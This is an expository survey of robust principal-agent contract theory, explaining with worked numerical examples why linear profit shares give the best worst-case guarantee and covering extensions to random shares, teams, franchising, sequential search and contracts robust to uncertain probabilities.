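In this model, the principal knows some of the agent's actions, with their costs and probabilities, and at least one of them has positive welfare. The agent may also have any other actions, including ones that cost him nothing, and the principal assigns no probabilities to what these might be. He knows all of his actions and takes the one that leaves him best off. Both parties are still risk neutral, and payments still cannot be negative. The principal ranks contracts by their guarantee, which is the lowest expected profit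 she could earn, whatever the full list of actions, as long as it includes the ones she knows.

### What a share guarantees

Suppose the principal knows only one action the agent can take, with an expected reward of 100 and a cost of 25, and offers him a share of 1/2. The agent nets 25 in expectation from this action, so he will take another only if it nets him at least as much. Since no action has a negative cost, his expected pay must then be at least 25. The principal keeps as much as she pays him, so her expected payoff is also at least 25, whichever action he takes.

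With any share α, she keeps (1 − α)x when the agent gets αx, which is (1 − α)/α times his payment. His average payment is at least his payoff, and his payoff is at least the αR − c that the known action gives him. Her guarantee is therefore

(1 − α)/α · (αR − c).

If she knows several actions, αR − c stands for the highest payoff that any of them gives him.

The guarantee cannot be higher than this, because the agent may have a free action with an expected reward of R − c/α. In the example this reward is 50, and the agent's half is 25, the same as he nets from the known action. If the free action brings in slightly more than 50, he prefers it, and the principal's profit drops from 50 to just over 25.

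| Share α | Agent's payoff from the known action | Expected reward of the worst free action | Guarantee | Profit if he can only take the known action or do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 16.7 | 11.7 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 58.3 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 25 |

If the principal were certain that the agent could only take the known action or do nothing, she would offer a share of 1/4 and earn 75. But that share just covers his cost, so he would switch to any free action that earned anything. If a free action earned 1, he would take it for a payment of 0.25, leaving her 0.75. A free action could earn arbitrarily little, so a share of 1/4 guarantees her nothing.

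### The best share

Multiplying out the guarantee gives

R + c − αR − c/α.

A larger share leaves the principal less of the known reward, but it also gives the agent a stronger reason not to switch to something worse for the principal. The two effects balance when R = c/α², so the best share is α = √(c/R) and the guarantee is (√R − √c)². With R = 100 and c = 25, the share is √(1/4) = 1/2 and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25.

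The guarantee is a large part of the known action's welfare only if the action costs little. If it cost 1 instead of 25, the principal would offer 10 percent and be guaranteed 81 of the 99 in welfare. If it cost 81, she would offer 90 percent and be guaranteed only 1 of the 19 in welfare.

When the principal knows several actions, she sets the share for the one with the highest √R − √c. In the three-action example, actions 2 and 3 gave her the same profit when she knew all the agent's options. When the agent may have others, she compares √4 − √1 = 1 for action 2 with √6 − √2 = 1.035 for action 3. She therefore offers the share for action 3, √(2/6) or about 58 percent, which guarantees her a profit of at least 1.07.

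The action on which the principal bases the share need not be the one with the highest welfare. Suppose she knows of two actions, one with a reward of 100 and a cost of 25, and another with a reward of 49 and a cost of 1. The first has the higher welfare, 75 against 48, but the second has the larger difference between the square roots of reward and cost, 7 − 1 = 6 against 10 − 5 = 5. She therefore offers the agent a share of one seventh, which guarantees her an expected payoff of at least 36.

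### Why no contract guarantees more

Carroll proves that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best share. The proof turns any contract into a share that guarantees at least as much. For example, suppose that the reward can be 0, 100 or 200 and that the known action gives these rewards with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its expected reward is again 100 and its cost is 25. The principal considers a flat bonus of 50 for any reward of 100 or more.

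1. Plot the payment against the reward. The bonus gives the points (0, 0), (100, 50) and (200, 50). An action's average reward and average payment are averages of these points, weighted by the action's probabilities, so every possible action lies in their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Here the hull is a triangle.
2. Find the agent's best payoff from a known action. The bonus pays him 37.5 on average, so he nets 12.5. He will only take actions that pay at least this much, which lie in the triangle at a height of 12.5 or more.
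3. Find the worst of these points for the principal. Her profit is the average reward minus the average payment, and it is lowest where the height of 12.5 meets the left edge of the triangle, at (25, 12.5). This is a free action that produces 100 one time in four and nothing otherwise. It leaves her 12.5, so the bonus guarantees 12.5.
4. Draw a supporting line through the worst point, meaning a line that touches the hull there and has the whole hull on one side. Here it runs along the left edge of the triangle, at a height of half the reward.
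5. Use the line as the new contract. It never pays less than the old one, so the agent's payoff from the known action cannot fall. Here the payments become 0, 50 and 100, and his payoff rises from 12.5 to 25. Along the line the principal keeps exactly as much as she pays, so her guarantee rises to 25 as well.
6. Remove any fixed sum. In general, the line gives an affine contract αx + β. At a reward of 0 it pays β, which cannot be negative because the line never lies below the old payments. Dropping β does not change how the agent ranks his actions, and it saves the principal β every time.

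In symbols, the supporting line gives two numbers, κ and λ, such that the old contract t satisfies

x − t(x) ≥ κ + λt(x) for every reward x.

Let U be the agent's best payoff from a known action under t. On average, the principal gets at least κ + λU under t, and this is exactly her guarantee because the line passes through the worst point. Under the new contract, the inequality between the principal's payoff and the agent's pay becomes an equality, and the agent's best payoff from the known actions is at least U, so the principal is still guaranteed at least κ + λU. The new contract has slope α = 1/(1 + λ).

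Carroll also has to show that λ is positive, since otherwise higher pay for the agent would not imply higher income for the principal. If λ were zero, the principal would keep at least the guarantee at every reward. But she keeps nothing at a reward of 0, so the guarantee could not be positive. A contract therefore has to tie her income to the agent's to give a positive guarantee. A nonlinear contract never pays him more than the line and at some rewards pays him less, which can make the known actions less attractive to him without raising her guarantee.

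The bonus looks better than the half share if the principal trusts her list. It costs her 37.5 on average instead of 50, so she earns 62.5 from the known action instead of 50. She saves by paying less for a reward of 200, but this also makes the known action less attractive to the agent, and he will leave it for worse alternatives.

### Two shorter proofs

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, reach the same result through linear programming duality, which also gave the lowest cost of implementing an action. The worst case for a given contract is the solution to a linear program that minimises the principal's average profit over the probabilities and cost of one extra action, provided that the agent nets at least U from it. The dual maximises κ + λU over κ and λ ≥ 0, subject to the inequality above for every reward. Raising each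 payment until its inequality holds with equality produces the affine contract.

For the bonus, the dual's solution is κ = 0 and λ = 1, which gives 0 + 1 · 12.5 = 12.5. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the two proofs are fundamentally the same. They also find the same best guarantee when they break ties against the principal instead of in her favour.

The other proof, which Carroll credits to Lucas Maestri, does not use a line. It replaces a contract with the share that equals the known action's average payment divided by its average reward, which is 37.5/100 = 0.375 for the bonus. The known action therefore gives both parties the same as before. An unknown action can hurt the principal only if its expected reward R′ is below the known action's R. Suppose that such an action attracts the agent under the share. A second action, with the same cost, that copies the known one with probability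 R′/R and otherwise produces nothing would attract him just as much under the old contract. It would also leave the principal no more than the first leaves her under the share. So the share guarantees at least as much as the old contract. In the example it guarantees 20.8, more than the bonus but less than a share of 1/2.

### When only a share is best

Other contracts can match the best share if the known actions never lead to some of the possible rewards. Suppose the known action always produced 100. The agent would net 25 from the bonus of 50, which would guarantee the principal 25, the same as a half share. The two contracts differ only in what they pay for 200, and that payment does not affect the agent's payoff from the known action.

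Carroll rules out such ties by assuming full support, which means that every known action except doing nothing at no cost produces every possible reward with positive probability. Moving any payment up to the line then raises the agent's payoff from the known action, which raises the principal's guarantee, so every contract with the highest guarantee is linear. Two different shares can still tie, but only if two known actions have the same value of √R − √c.

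### Adding realism

One obvious objection is that the worst case is unrealistic, because the agent produces an expected reward of 50 at no cost. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort*, a short summary from 2013, reports that a linear contract is still optimal if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected reward and this minimum is a convex function, meaning its slope never decreases. Suppose she knows that an expected reward of R costs the agent at least R²/800. At a share of 1/2, the worst action for her that the agent might still choose has an expected reward of 58.6 and costs him 4.3. Her guarantee therefore rises from 25 to 29.3.

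The minimum cost may depend on more than the average reward. A steady reward may be harder to produce than an erratic one with the same mean. The principal may also observe other things that bear on the agent's cost, such as customer complaints or hours of machine use. Carroll proves that one of the best contracts then pays a fixed sum plus a fixed rate on each relevant measure, though some of the rates may be negative. If the minimum cost falls as the variance of the reward rises, the relevant measures are the reward and its square, so the best contract is linear in those two measures and quadratic in the reward.

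The principal still offers a pure share when the agent has a good outside offer. If the agent's known action has an expected output of 100 and costs him 25, and he must be able to expect at least 35 after that cost, a share of 0.6 guarantees the principal 23.3. A share of 1/2 plus a fixed sum of 10 guarantees her only 15.

Carroll also shows that the principal cannot gain by offering several contracts and letting the agent pick one, even though his choice might reveal what he can do. Let t₀ be the contract that an agent with only the known actions would pick from the menu, and suppose that some extra action would make t₀ earn her less than the menu's guarantee. An agent with this extra action would pick another contract only if it paid him at least as much for that action as t₀ does. She would then keep no more than under t₀, so the menu could not have had the higher guarantee.

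The principal would do better if she could see the agent's full list of actions before writing the contract. In the worst case for the half share, the agent has a free action that brings in 50, and a principal who knew this could pay nothing and keep the 50. Carroll proves that if she knew the list, whatever it was, she could earn more than the guarantee of the best single contract by at least some fixed margin. This is why she can improve her guarantee by drawing the share at random, as in the work of Kambhampati and colleagues.

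### Ranking contracts by the worst case

Few employers choose a pay scheme by imagining its worst outcome, but Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, a survey of such models, replies that few maximise an average over a complete set of probabilities either. He places real decisions somewhere between the two and uses the worst-case criterion to study the properties of contracts. In the 2015 paper he suggests that people who write contracts may settle for one that does reasonably well in a range of rough models, without finding the best contract for any of them.

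Following the criterion can still reduce the principal's profit. If the agent has no unknown actions, a share of 1/2 earns her 50 when she could have earned 75. The criterion also ignores any partial knowledge she has about the unknown actions. Suppose she is confident that none of them would bring in more than 10. A share of 25/90, or about 28 percent, is then enough for the agent to choose the known action, and it guarantees her about 72. A share as high as 1/2 makes sense only if she cannot rule out a nearly free action that brings in about half as much as the known one.

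The survey also notes that robust contracts need not be simple. Phone contracts and software licences guard against surprises by listing them one by one, and worst-case problems can have very complicated solutions. The flat-rate result in this model depends on one particular kind of ignorance, namely that the principal does not know every action available to the agent.

### How much the agent might be able to do

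The guarantees and the best contract stay the same if the principal assumes the agent has at most one unknown action. But that action must be allowed to be almost anything. Carroll warns that the result fails if unknown actions have to be close to the known ones, because the worst point might then lie inside the hull, where no supporting line passes through it.

Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, state this requirement exactly and call it richness. If the agent might respond to a contract with some set of probabilities, he might also respond with any other set that has the same expected reward and a higher expected payment. Under the bonus of 50, for example, producing 200 one time in eight and producing 100 one time in four both bring in 25 on average, but the second pays the agent twice as much. A principal who thinks the first is possible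 must therefore also allow for the second. The assumption is reasonable for a salesperson who can split, delay or combine orders, but less so for a worker on an assembly line.

When the principal deals with an organisation, richness alone does not guarantee that a linear contract is best, so Walton and Carroll add a condition on how the organisation reacts to a change of contract. If the new contract pays more for every response the organisation might have made before, and less for some response it would not have made, the organisation must still not choose the one that now pays less. The condition holds if the principal pays a supervisor who hires the worker and knows everything the worker can do. It can fail if the supervisor knows no more than the principal and also ranks contracts by their worst case, and a linear contract may then no longer be best.

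### What the principal has to know

In the model, the principal knows some actions completely and others not at all, a mixture that Dütting and colleagues also remark on in their 2018 paper. The two parties agree on the probabilities of the results for every action, known or unknown. Carroll's explanation is that these probabilities depend on physical events that may be fairly familiar, while the list of everything an agent could do is too abstract for the principal to assign probabilities to it.

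The assumption matters less for a fixed share than for other contracts, because the guarantee of a share depends only on the known action's expected reward and cost, and errors in these have limited effects. At a share of 1/2, the guarantee falls from 25 to 20 if the known action costs 30 instead of 25, or if its expected reward is 90 instead of 100. Errors in the cost matter more at low shares, because each extra unit of cost lowers the guarantee of a share α by (1 − α)/α, which is 1 at a share of 1/2 and 9 at a share of 10 percent.

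Limited liability, which rules out negative payments, matters much more because it lowers the principal's best guarantee from 75 to 25. Without it, she could sell the project to the agent for 75, the welfare of the known action. He would accept because the known action lets him break even, and she would have 75 whatever other actions he could take.

Economists often assume that the principal knows every action, and then allow her only linear contracts to keep the mathematics manageable. Carroll cautions that his theorem does not justify this practice. The best linear contract for a known list of actions generally differs from the one with the highest guarantee. In the example, the best share for the known list is 1/4 and the share with the highest guarantee is 1/2, so the usual model would predict half the commission that a principal worried about unknown actions would pay.

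### Earlier worst-case arguments

Carroll calls the mathematics of his main result rather simple and is surprised that it did not appear much earlier. Hurwicz and Shapiro's *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain Under Incomplete Information* (1977), a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1978, came close with a model of a landlord and a sharecropper. Producing y costs the worker ay², and the landlord does not know a. With a share k, the worker produces k/(2a) and the landlord gains k(1 − k)/(2a), which is highest at k = 1/2 for every a. The earlier example of adjustable effort is the case a = 1/2. A guarantee in money would be useless, because a might be so large that the worker produces almost nothing. Hurwicz and Shapiro therefore divide the landlord's gain by what he could have gained if he had known a. An even split always secures half of that, and they prove that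 no other rule secures as much, even among rules with jumps and kinks. However, if the landlord knows an upper or lower limit on a, or if the cost rises with a power of output other than 2, some other rule does at least as well with every worker and better with some.

Sylvain Chassang (2013) found the same lower bound on the principal's profit from a share, by the same calculation as Carroll. He also proved that a linear contract is best in a certain class of situations, but he too used a ratio, the principal's profit divided by the highest possible welfare. In Carroll's model, the known action keeps the principal's worst-case profit above zero, so she can measure her guarantee in money. That action can have any cost and any outcome probabilities.

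## Random shares, teams and cases where another contract guarantees more

Carroll's theorem covers every contract the principal could write, but it assumes that she offers a single one. She could instead draw one at random from several. Suppose again that she knows a single action, with an expected reward of 100 and a cost of 25, so the best single share is 50 percent and guarantees her 25. She now tosses a coin to choose between shares of 50 and 30 percent, and tells the agent the result before he acts.

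Drawing the agent's share at random, 30 or 50 percent with equal chances, raises the principal's guarantee to 30. The free action that is worst for her at a share of 50 percent brings in 50, and the one that is worst for her at 30 percent brings in 16.7. The agent has the same actions available whichever share is drawn. If he has both of these, he takes the one that brings in 50 at either share, because both are free and it earns him more. The principal then keeps 25 or 35 with equal chances, and no other list of actions leaves her less on average.

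The agent has to see the result of the toss before he acts. Otherwise he would respond to the average share of 40 percent, and the principal could have offered him that instead.

Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that whenever the best single contract pays the agent a positive share of output, the principal can guarantee herself more by tossing a fair coin between that share and a slightly lower one. In the worst case the agent produces the same at both shares, and half the time she pays him less for it. The proof extends to a risk-averse agent, but it needs limited liability. Without limited liability, selling the agent the project guarantees her 75, and no lottery can guarantee more because the known action may be the only one he has.

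The second share must not be too low. If the principal offers 50 or 20 percent with equal probability, she has to allow for an action with an expected reward of 83.3 and a cost of 16.7. At a share of 50 percent, this action nets the agent 25, as much as the known action does. At 20 percent it nets him nothing, so he may choose not to work. Her average profit is then only 20.8.

### The best lottery

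A lottery could include contracts of any shape, so Carroll's argument for a fixed share does not establish which contracts belong in it. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the principal can replace every contract in a lottery with a share, keep the probabilities, and have at least as high a guarantee. Changing one contract can change what the agent does under the others, because an unknown action that is bad for the principal under one contract is available to him under all of them. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that she can always avoid this problem by replacing the contracts one at a time in a suitable order.

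It remains to find the best probabilities. Suppose first that the principal uses only multiples of 10 percent. For the action with a reward of 100 and a cost of 25, this is the best lottery:

| Share | Probability | Fraction she keeps | Probability × fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.2% | 0.9 | 0.1004 |
| 20% | 12.6% | 0.8 | 0.1004 |
| 30% | 14.3% | 0.7 | 0.1004 |
| 40% | 16.7% | 0.6 | 0.1004 |
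| 50% | 20.1% | 0.5 | 0.1004 |
| 60% | 25.1% | 0.4 | 0.1004 |

The less she keeps at a share, the more often she offers it, and the last column is the same throughout. An extra unit of expected reward is therefore worth the same to her at whichever share the agent produces it. Her guarantee follows in three steps:

1. At a share of 10 percent, the agent nets at most a tenth of the expected reward he produces, since his costs are not negative.
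2. When his share rises by ten points, his payoff rises by at most a tenth of the reward he produces at the higher share. Otherwise he would have done better to take the new action at the old share.
3. His payoff at 60 percent is therefore at most a tenth of the six expected rewards added together. The known action gives him 35 at that share, so the six rewards add up to at least 350. The principal's average profit is at least 0.1004 · 350, or about 35.2.

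Finer steps do slightly better, and in the limit the principal draws from a continuous range of shares. Write U(α) for the agent's best payoff from a known action at share α, here 100α − 25. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the highest guarantee of any lottery is the largest value of

U(α) / (−ln(1 − α)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If α* is the share that gives this largest value, the principal draws a share between 0 and α*, and the probability that it is at most α is

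G(α) = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − α*).

In the example, α* is about 0.618 and the guarantee is about 38.2, compared with 25 from the best single share. Kambhampati and colleagues work through the same action in units of 25, with an expected reward of 4 and a cost of 1. They report a top share of 0.618 and a guarantee of 1.530, which is about 38.2 in the example's units.

No other contract or lottery can guarantee more, because the agent may have a range of unknown actions. The range starts with a free action that brings in 38.2 and ends with the known action. About halfway up in cost, an action costing 11.7 brings in 76.5. The costs are such that at any share α up to α*, the agent takes the action with an expected reward of 38.2/(1 − α), of which the principal keeps 38.2. She therefore earns the same whatever share she draws, and has no reason to change the share after the draw. Kambhampati and colleagues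 conclude that she need not commit to the lottery and cannot improve on it by letting the agent choose from a menu.

### Who gains from the lottery

When the principal knows only one action, the gain depends on how much of the reward its cost uses up. For an expected reward of 100, the formulas give:

| Cost of the known action | Best single share | Its guarantee | Top share in the best lottery | Guarantee of the lottery | Ratio |
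|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 81 | 13.8% | 86.2 | 1.06 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 | 61.8% | 38.2 | 1.53 |
| 81 | 90% | 1 | 95.3% | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the ratio grows without limit as the cost approaches the reward, but the amounts of money are then small. With a cost of 81, the lottery adds 3.7 to the guarantee, less than it adds with a cost of 1.

The principal gains from the lottery because she often pays the agent less for the same work, and sometimes pays him more and gets better work. With a cost of 25, the lottery gives him more than the single share of 50 percent about 28 percent of the time. The agent can gain as well. In the case with a reward of 4 and a cost of 1, Kambhampati and colleagues also assume that the principal knows of a free action with an expected reward of 5/4. The best single contract then pays the agent practically nothing and relies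 on the free action, so any positive share makes him better off. The lottery raises the principal's guarantee from 1.25 to 1.53.

But both parties can also lose from the lottery. Both it and a half share protect the principal against other options the agent may have, but the lottery reduces her profit more if he has none. If the agent in the main example can only take the known action or stay at home, a share of 50 percent earns the principal 50 and nets him 25. The lottery earns her 38.2 and nets him 14.3 on average. About 30 percent of the time, it offers him less than the 25 percent he needs to cover his cost, so he stays at home and neither of them gains anything.

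The value of the lottery also depends on when the agent's unknown options arise. The calculation assumes that his list of options is fixed before the draw. If the list could depend on the drawn share, the worst case could differ for each share. The lottery would then guarantee the average of the separate guarantees, about 14.7 in the example, and the best single share would be the better choice. Kambhampati acknowledges that a principal may reasonably see her situation this way. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that if she is uncertain about which agent she has hired or which technologies exist, a draw just before she presents the contract should not affect either. That argument is convincing for technologies, but less so for a salesperson who starts looking for shortcuts only after seeing his commission rate.

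### Teams and other organisations

The principal often contracts with a group. Walton and Carroll show that a share remains best for an organisation if its possible responses are rich enough and it reacts sensibly to a change in pay. They also prove a near converse. Suppose the organisation's responses are rich but it reacts in the wrong way to some change between two contracts, neither of which the principal could rule out in advance. Then, for some ways she might value the results, a nonlinear contract guarantees more than any share. For a principal who pays a supervisor, Walton and Carroll add a case between the two described earlier. A share is still best if the supervisor may know some actions that the principal does not and chooses the worker's contract for what it guarantees whatever the other actions are.

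*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) studies agents who produce a result together. In the 2017 draft, the agents know what each can do, but the principal knows only some of the possible combinations of actions. The best contracts align the agents' interests, so that one agent's pay rises in fixed proportion to another's. If the team must divide exactly what it produces, each member receives a fixed share, as in a partnership. If an outside owner keeps the remainder, a linear contract also gives her the best guarantee.

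A nonlinear sharing rule can lead partners to reduce their average output. Suppose partner A receives the first 50 of output and partner B receives the rest. Output is 0 or 200 with equal chances, so A gets 25 on average and B gets 75. A may be able to replace this gamble with a steady 90 without extra effort, which would give him 50 and leave 40 for B. B may then be able to replace the steady 90, also without extra effort, with a 40 percent chance of 200. Output would then average 80, and B would get 60 on average. A can respond with a steady 70, B with a gamble that averages 60, and so on. Each change raises the average pay of the partner who makes it and lowers average output. With an even split, a partner who lowered average output would lower his own pay.

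*Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (Carroll and Bolte, 2023) reports Dai and Toikka's finding that any nonlinear sharing rule is open to such a "race to the bottom", which can end with no output. With fixed shares, each member still bears the whole cost of his effort but receives only part of what it brings in, so he is tempted to leave the work to others. Dai and Toikka find that a team can have a positive guarantee if and only if its known technology is productive enough.

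Carroll and Bolte obtain essentially the same condition when both the principal and the agent must make an effort. Their leading application is franchising, in which the franchisor looks after the brand and the franchisee runs the shop. The principal first decides whether to supply an input, which costs her k, and the agent can produce something only if she does. She knows some of his actions. There is no limited liability, so the contract can combine a share for the agent with a fee that he pays. A contract can guarantee both parties enough to make it worthwhile only if some known action, which costs the agent c, has an expected reward of at least (√c + √k)². If c and k are both 25, the reward has to be at least 100, although any reward above 50 would produce positive welfare.

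A linear contract is best in this setting. The principal recovers through the fee what the agent expects to earn from his known actions, so she would like to give him as large a share as possible and collect a larger fee. But she must keep enough of the reward to make her own input worthwhile, and this determines the share.

Suppose the input costs the principal 4 and lets the agent produce 24 at a cost to him of 8. The best contract charges the agent a fee of 8 and gives him two thirds of the reward. In the worst case, he has a free action that brings in 12. The principal's third is then 4, which just covers the input, so her guarantee is the fee of 8. If the agent's share were any larger, she could not be sure that her own share would cover the input.

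A nonlinear contract can guarantee the principal more than any linear one if she has a choice of inputs. Suppose she also has a cheaper input, which costs her 2 and lets the agent produce 12 at a cost of 3. Under the contract just described, this input guarantees her 8.5 rather than 8, so she would choose it. The agent would then net 8 − 3 − 8 = −3, so he would not sign. Carroll and Bolte repair the contract by giving the agent nothing back for rewards up to 12 and then raising his payment steeply, so that he still gets 16 back for a reward of 24. With the cheaper input, the agent would now do nothing, leaving the principal at most 6. She therefore supplies the better input, and her guarantee is 8 again, which no linear contract achieves.

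The repair works because the agent can predict exactly how the principal will choose. Carroll and Bolte add uncertainty on her side in three ways. She may know more about the agent's actions than an outside observer does, she may have inputs that no one foresaw, or she may know his full list of actions when she chooses. A linear contract is best in all three versions.

### What the principal would have to know

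A share's guarantee depends on how little the principal knows. She must allow for the possibility that the agent will produce any given average reward in whatever pattern pays him most. A share is still best when she also knows a convex minimum cost for each expected reward, because that knowledge concerns only averages. When she knows something about the pattern of results, or about how the agent gets from one option to another, another contract can guarantee more.

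Kambhampati and colleagues count Antic's 2021 model among those in which the best single contract is not a share, along with Rosenthal's work of 2023 and 2025. In Antic's model, the principal knows a lower limit on how productive any unknown action can be, according to Liu (2022) in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*. She also considers only actions for which better results are stronger evidence of the more productive action, according to Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025) in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*.

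In a second kind of model, the principal learns from past behaviour. Antic and Georgiadis, and separately Burkett and Rosenthal, assume that she starts with no list of the agent's possible actions. She knows which results he tended to produce under a few earlier contracts, but not what it cost him to produce them, and she guards against every list of actions that would explain his choices. The best contract again need not pay the agent a fixed share of output. Liu reports that it includes a component that compensates the agent. Liu's own model has a similar component, and there the principal sometimes does best to offer the earlier contract again with compensation added.

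Another case involves several agents who work separately. In Kambhampati (2024), *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, the principal knows that no agent's actions affect another's results, but she does not know all the actions available to them. The paper proves that, very generally, the contracts with the best guarantee link the agents' pay rather than paying each agent only for his own results. If the agents are alike and each can only succeed or fail, each one earns more when the other succeeds.

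In Carroll's model, the agent chooses one action, once. Durandard and colleagues instead let him try projects one after another, paying the cost of each, and hand over the best result he has found. The principal knows only one of the projects. She can then guarantee herself the entire welfare of that project with a debt contract, more than a linear contract guarantees.

Suppose the known project costs 25 to try and yields 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Under a debt contract with a threshold of 100, the agent receives 100 if the result is 200 and nothing otherwise. He gets 25 on average, which equals his cost, and the principal gets 75. In Carroll's model the same contract guarantees her nothing, because the agent would choose a free action with a tiny chance of producing 200 over the known one. Here he can try the free project first and, if it fails, still try the known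 one. He stops without trying the known project only if another project already pays him something, which requires a result above 100. The principal then collects 100, more than the 75 she expects from the known project.

A share has the opposite effect. If the agent gets half of the reward and finds a free project that yields 66.7 for certain, he can already secure 33.3. Trying the known project would raise his expected pay by 25, which is no more than it costs him, so he stops, and the principal also gets 33.3. No other share guarantees her more. Durandard and colleagues explain that their principal fears an agent who settles too early for a small, safe reward, whereas Carroll's fears one who gambles.

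A contract that pays the agent nothing for the first 75 and four sevenths of everything above it secures the whole 75, as debt does. Any best contract must pay nothing for results up to the known project's welfare and just cover the agent's cost of trying that project. Both contracts rely on the agent trying the known project when he is indifferent, but Durandard and colleagues show that a contract close to debt secures an amount as close to 75 as the principal likes without this assumption. If the principal knows several projects, she generally cannot secure all of the welfare, though the best contract still pays nothing for the lowest results.

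They also point out that their model is equivalent to Carroll's if the principal also knows that an agent who can search two projects can try the first and go on to the second only if the first disappoints. The principal can therefore rule out any list that contains the two projects but not this combination, including the lists that make debt fail in Carroll's model.

A share can remain the best contract even when the principal learns from experience. In Liu's model she hires two agents in turn and sees which action the first one took, including its cost. If the second agent keeps all the old actions and may have new ones, the best contract is a share in both periods. If the two agents have exactly the same actions, she also learns that no available action would have been better for the first agent than the one he took. The best second contract can then be nonlinear, but only if the first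 was nonlinear too. If the first was a share, the best second contract is also a share, and Liu proves that starting with a share gives the best guarantee over both periods. From an agent on a share, she learns that no action has a higher αR − c than the one he took, which tells her only about the actions' expected output and cost.

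## When only the average result of each action is fixed

Suppose a task can bring in 0, 5 or 10. The agent can stay at home, which produces nothing, or work, which costs him 2 and brings in 5 on average. The principal knows these figures, but not how likely each reward is when the agent works. If work leads to 0 or 10 with equal chances, a bonus of 4 for a reward of 10 pays him 2 on average, just enough to cover his cost. If work always brings in 5, he never earns the bonus, so he stays at home. A 40% share of the reward pays him 2 on average in both cases.

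She could also pay 4 for any reward of 5 or more. He would then work in both cases, but she might pay twice as much as with the share.

| Contract | Profit if work brings in 0 or 10 | Profit if work always brings in 5 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for a reward of 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 for a reward of 5 or 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### Why a share gives the best guarantee

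Dütting and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2018. In their model, the principal knows the cost and expected reward of every action and allows for all reward probabilities that fit those averages. The agent knows the true probabilities. They proved that the best share guarantees the principal at least as much as any other contract without negative payments. The theorem concerns tasks with three or more possible rewards, because with only two the average determines the probabilities.

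Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives a short proof. Take any contract t, and call the highest possible reward X.

1. One possibility is that every action leads only to 0 or X. An action with expected reward R then leads to X with probability R/X.
2. Draw a straight line, the chord, from the payment for 0 to the payment for X. If only these two rewards occur, the average payment for an action is the height of the chord at R. Payments for the rewards in between make no difference, whether they lie above the chord or below it.
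3. Replace the contract with the affine contract that pays along the chord. With these probabilities it pays the same on average for every action, so the agent makes the same choice and the principal earns the same profit.
4. The affine contract earns her this profit whatever the probabilities are. The old contract earns it in one possible case, so its guarantee can't be higher.
5. The affine contract includes a fixed sum, t(0), which cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves the agent's choice unchanged and saves her t(0) every time. What remains is a share.

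If t(0) is larger than t(X), the chord slopes downwards. The agent then never takes an action with a higher expected reward than his zero-cost action, so the principal does at least as well by paying nothing.

In a longer proof, Dütting and colleagues consider the payments in between. If one lies above the chord, they let the agent's chosen action lead to that reward, which makes the contract more expensive than the chord. The bonus for 5 or 10 in the table has this flaw. If a payment lies below the chord, they let the other actions lead to that reward. The agent then finds those actions less attractive and makes the same choice. They also assume that a reward of 0 is possible. If the lowest reward is a larger amount ℓ, the best contract pays a share of the improvement over ℓ, α(x − ℓ).

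In the three-action example with rewards of 0, 1 and 7, the contract (0, 0, 3) earns the principal 3.5 if she has the probabilities right. If she knows only that actions 2 and 3 have average rewards of 4 and 6, action 2 might lead to a reward of 7 with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. The agent would then take action 2, and the principal would earn 4 − 12/7, or about 2.29. The best linear contract earns her 3 for any probabilities with those averages.

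Uncertainty about the probabilities does not change the share the principal offers, but the possibility of unknown actions does. In the earlier example, with an expected reward of 100 and a cost of 25, she offered half instead of a quarter because the agent might have had actions she didn't know about. If she is sure that the agent's only alternative is to stay at home, and is unsure only about the probabilities, she still offers a quarter and can count on 75. When the principal knows every average, the known-averages theorem therefore justifies looking only for the best share for a known list of actions. Carroll's theorem does not justify this, because it allows for unknown actions.

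### Several measured results

An employer may measure both a salesperson's orders and his customers' ratings. In Zuo's model, the agent divides his effort among several tasks, each with its own measure. The principal knows the average of every measure at every level of effort, the cost of that effort to the agent, and its value to her. For any contract, there is one that pays a fixed rate on each measure, possibly a different rate for each, and guarantees her at least as much.

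The chord is no longer enough when there are two measures. Suppose each runs from 0 to 10 and averages 5. Both might be 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, or exactly one might be 10 each time, with the other at 0. A bonus of 4 paid only when both are 10 costs the principal 2 on average in the first case and nothing in the second, and she cannot tell from the averages which case she faces.

Zuo instead finds the highest average pay the agent could get at each level of effort, over all probabilities that fit the fixed averages. This is the concave envelope of the contract. At the effort where the envelope exceeds the agent's cost by the most, a flat plane touches the envelope from above, and the plane's slope in each direction equals the agent's marginal cost of effort in that direction. If the plane is used as an affine contract, the agent chooses this effort. The original contract leads to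 the same effort and the same average pay if the only results that occur are those for which the two contracts pay the same amount. The affine contract therefore guarantees the principal at least as much as the original, and removing its fixed payment leaves a linear contract with a rate for each measure.

Under such a contract, the principal pays k times the agent's cost if doubling every effort multiplies that cost by 2ᵏ, tripling every effort multiplies it by 3ᵏ, and so on. In the earlier example of adjustable effort, k was 2, so she paid twice his cost.

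The theorem has narrower assumptions than the chord proof. The agent's cost has to rise at an increasing rate, so the theorem does not cover cases where the agent chooses from a short list of separate actions. Zuo also considers several principals who share one agent. Whatever contracts they use, some set of affine contracts gives each of them at least as high a guarantee, but each principal might not choose hers on her own. For teams, the paper assumes that the output needs every member and that the members do not know the probabilities either. If any member's contract is not affine, no positive efforts are best for every member under all the probabilities they consider possible.

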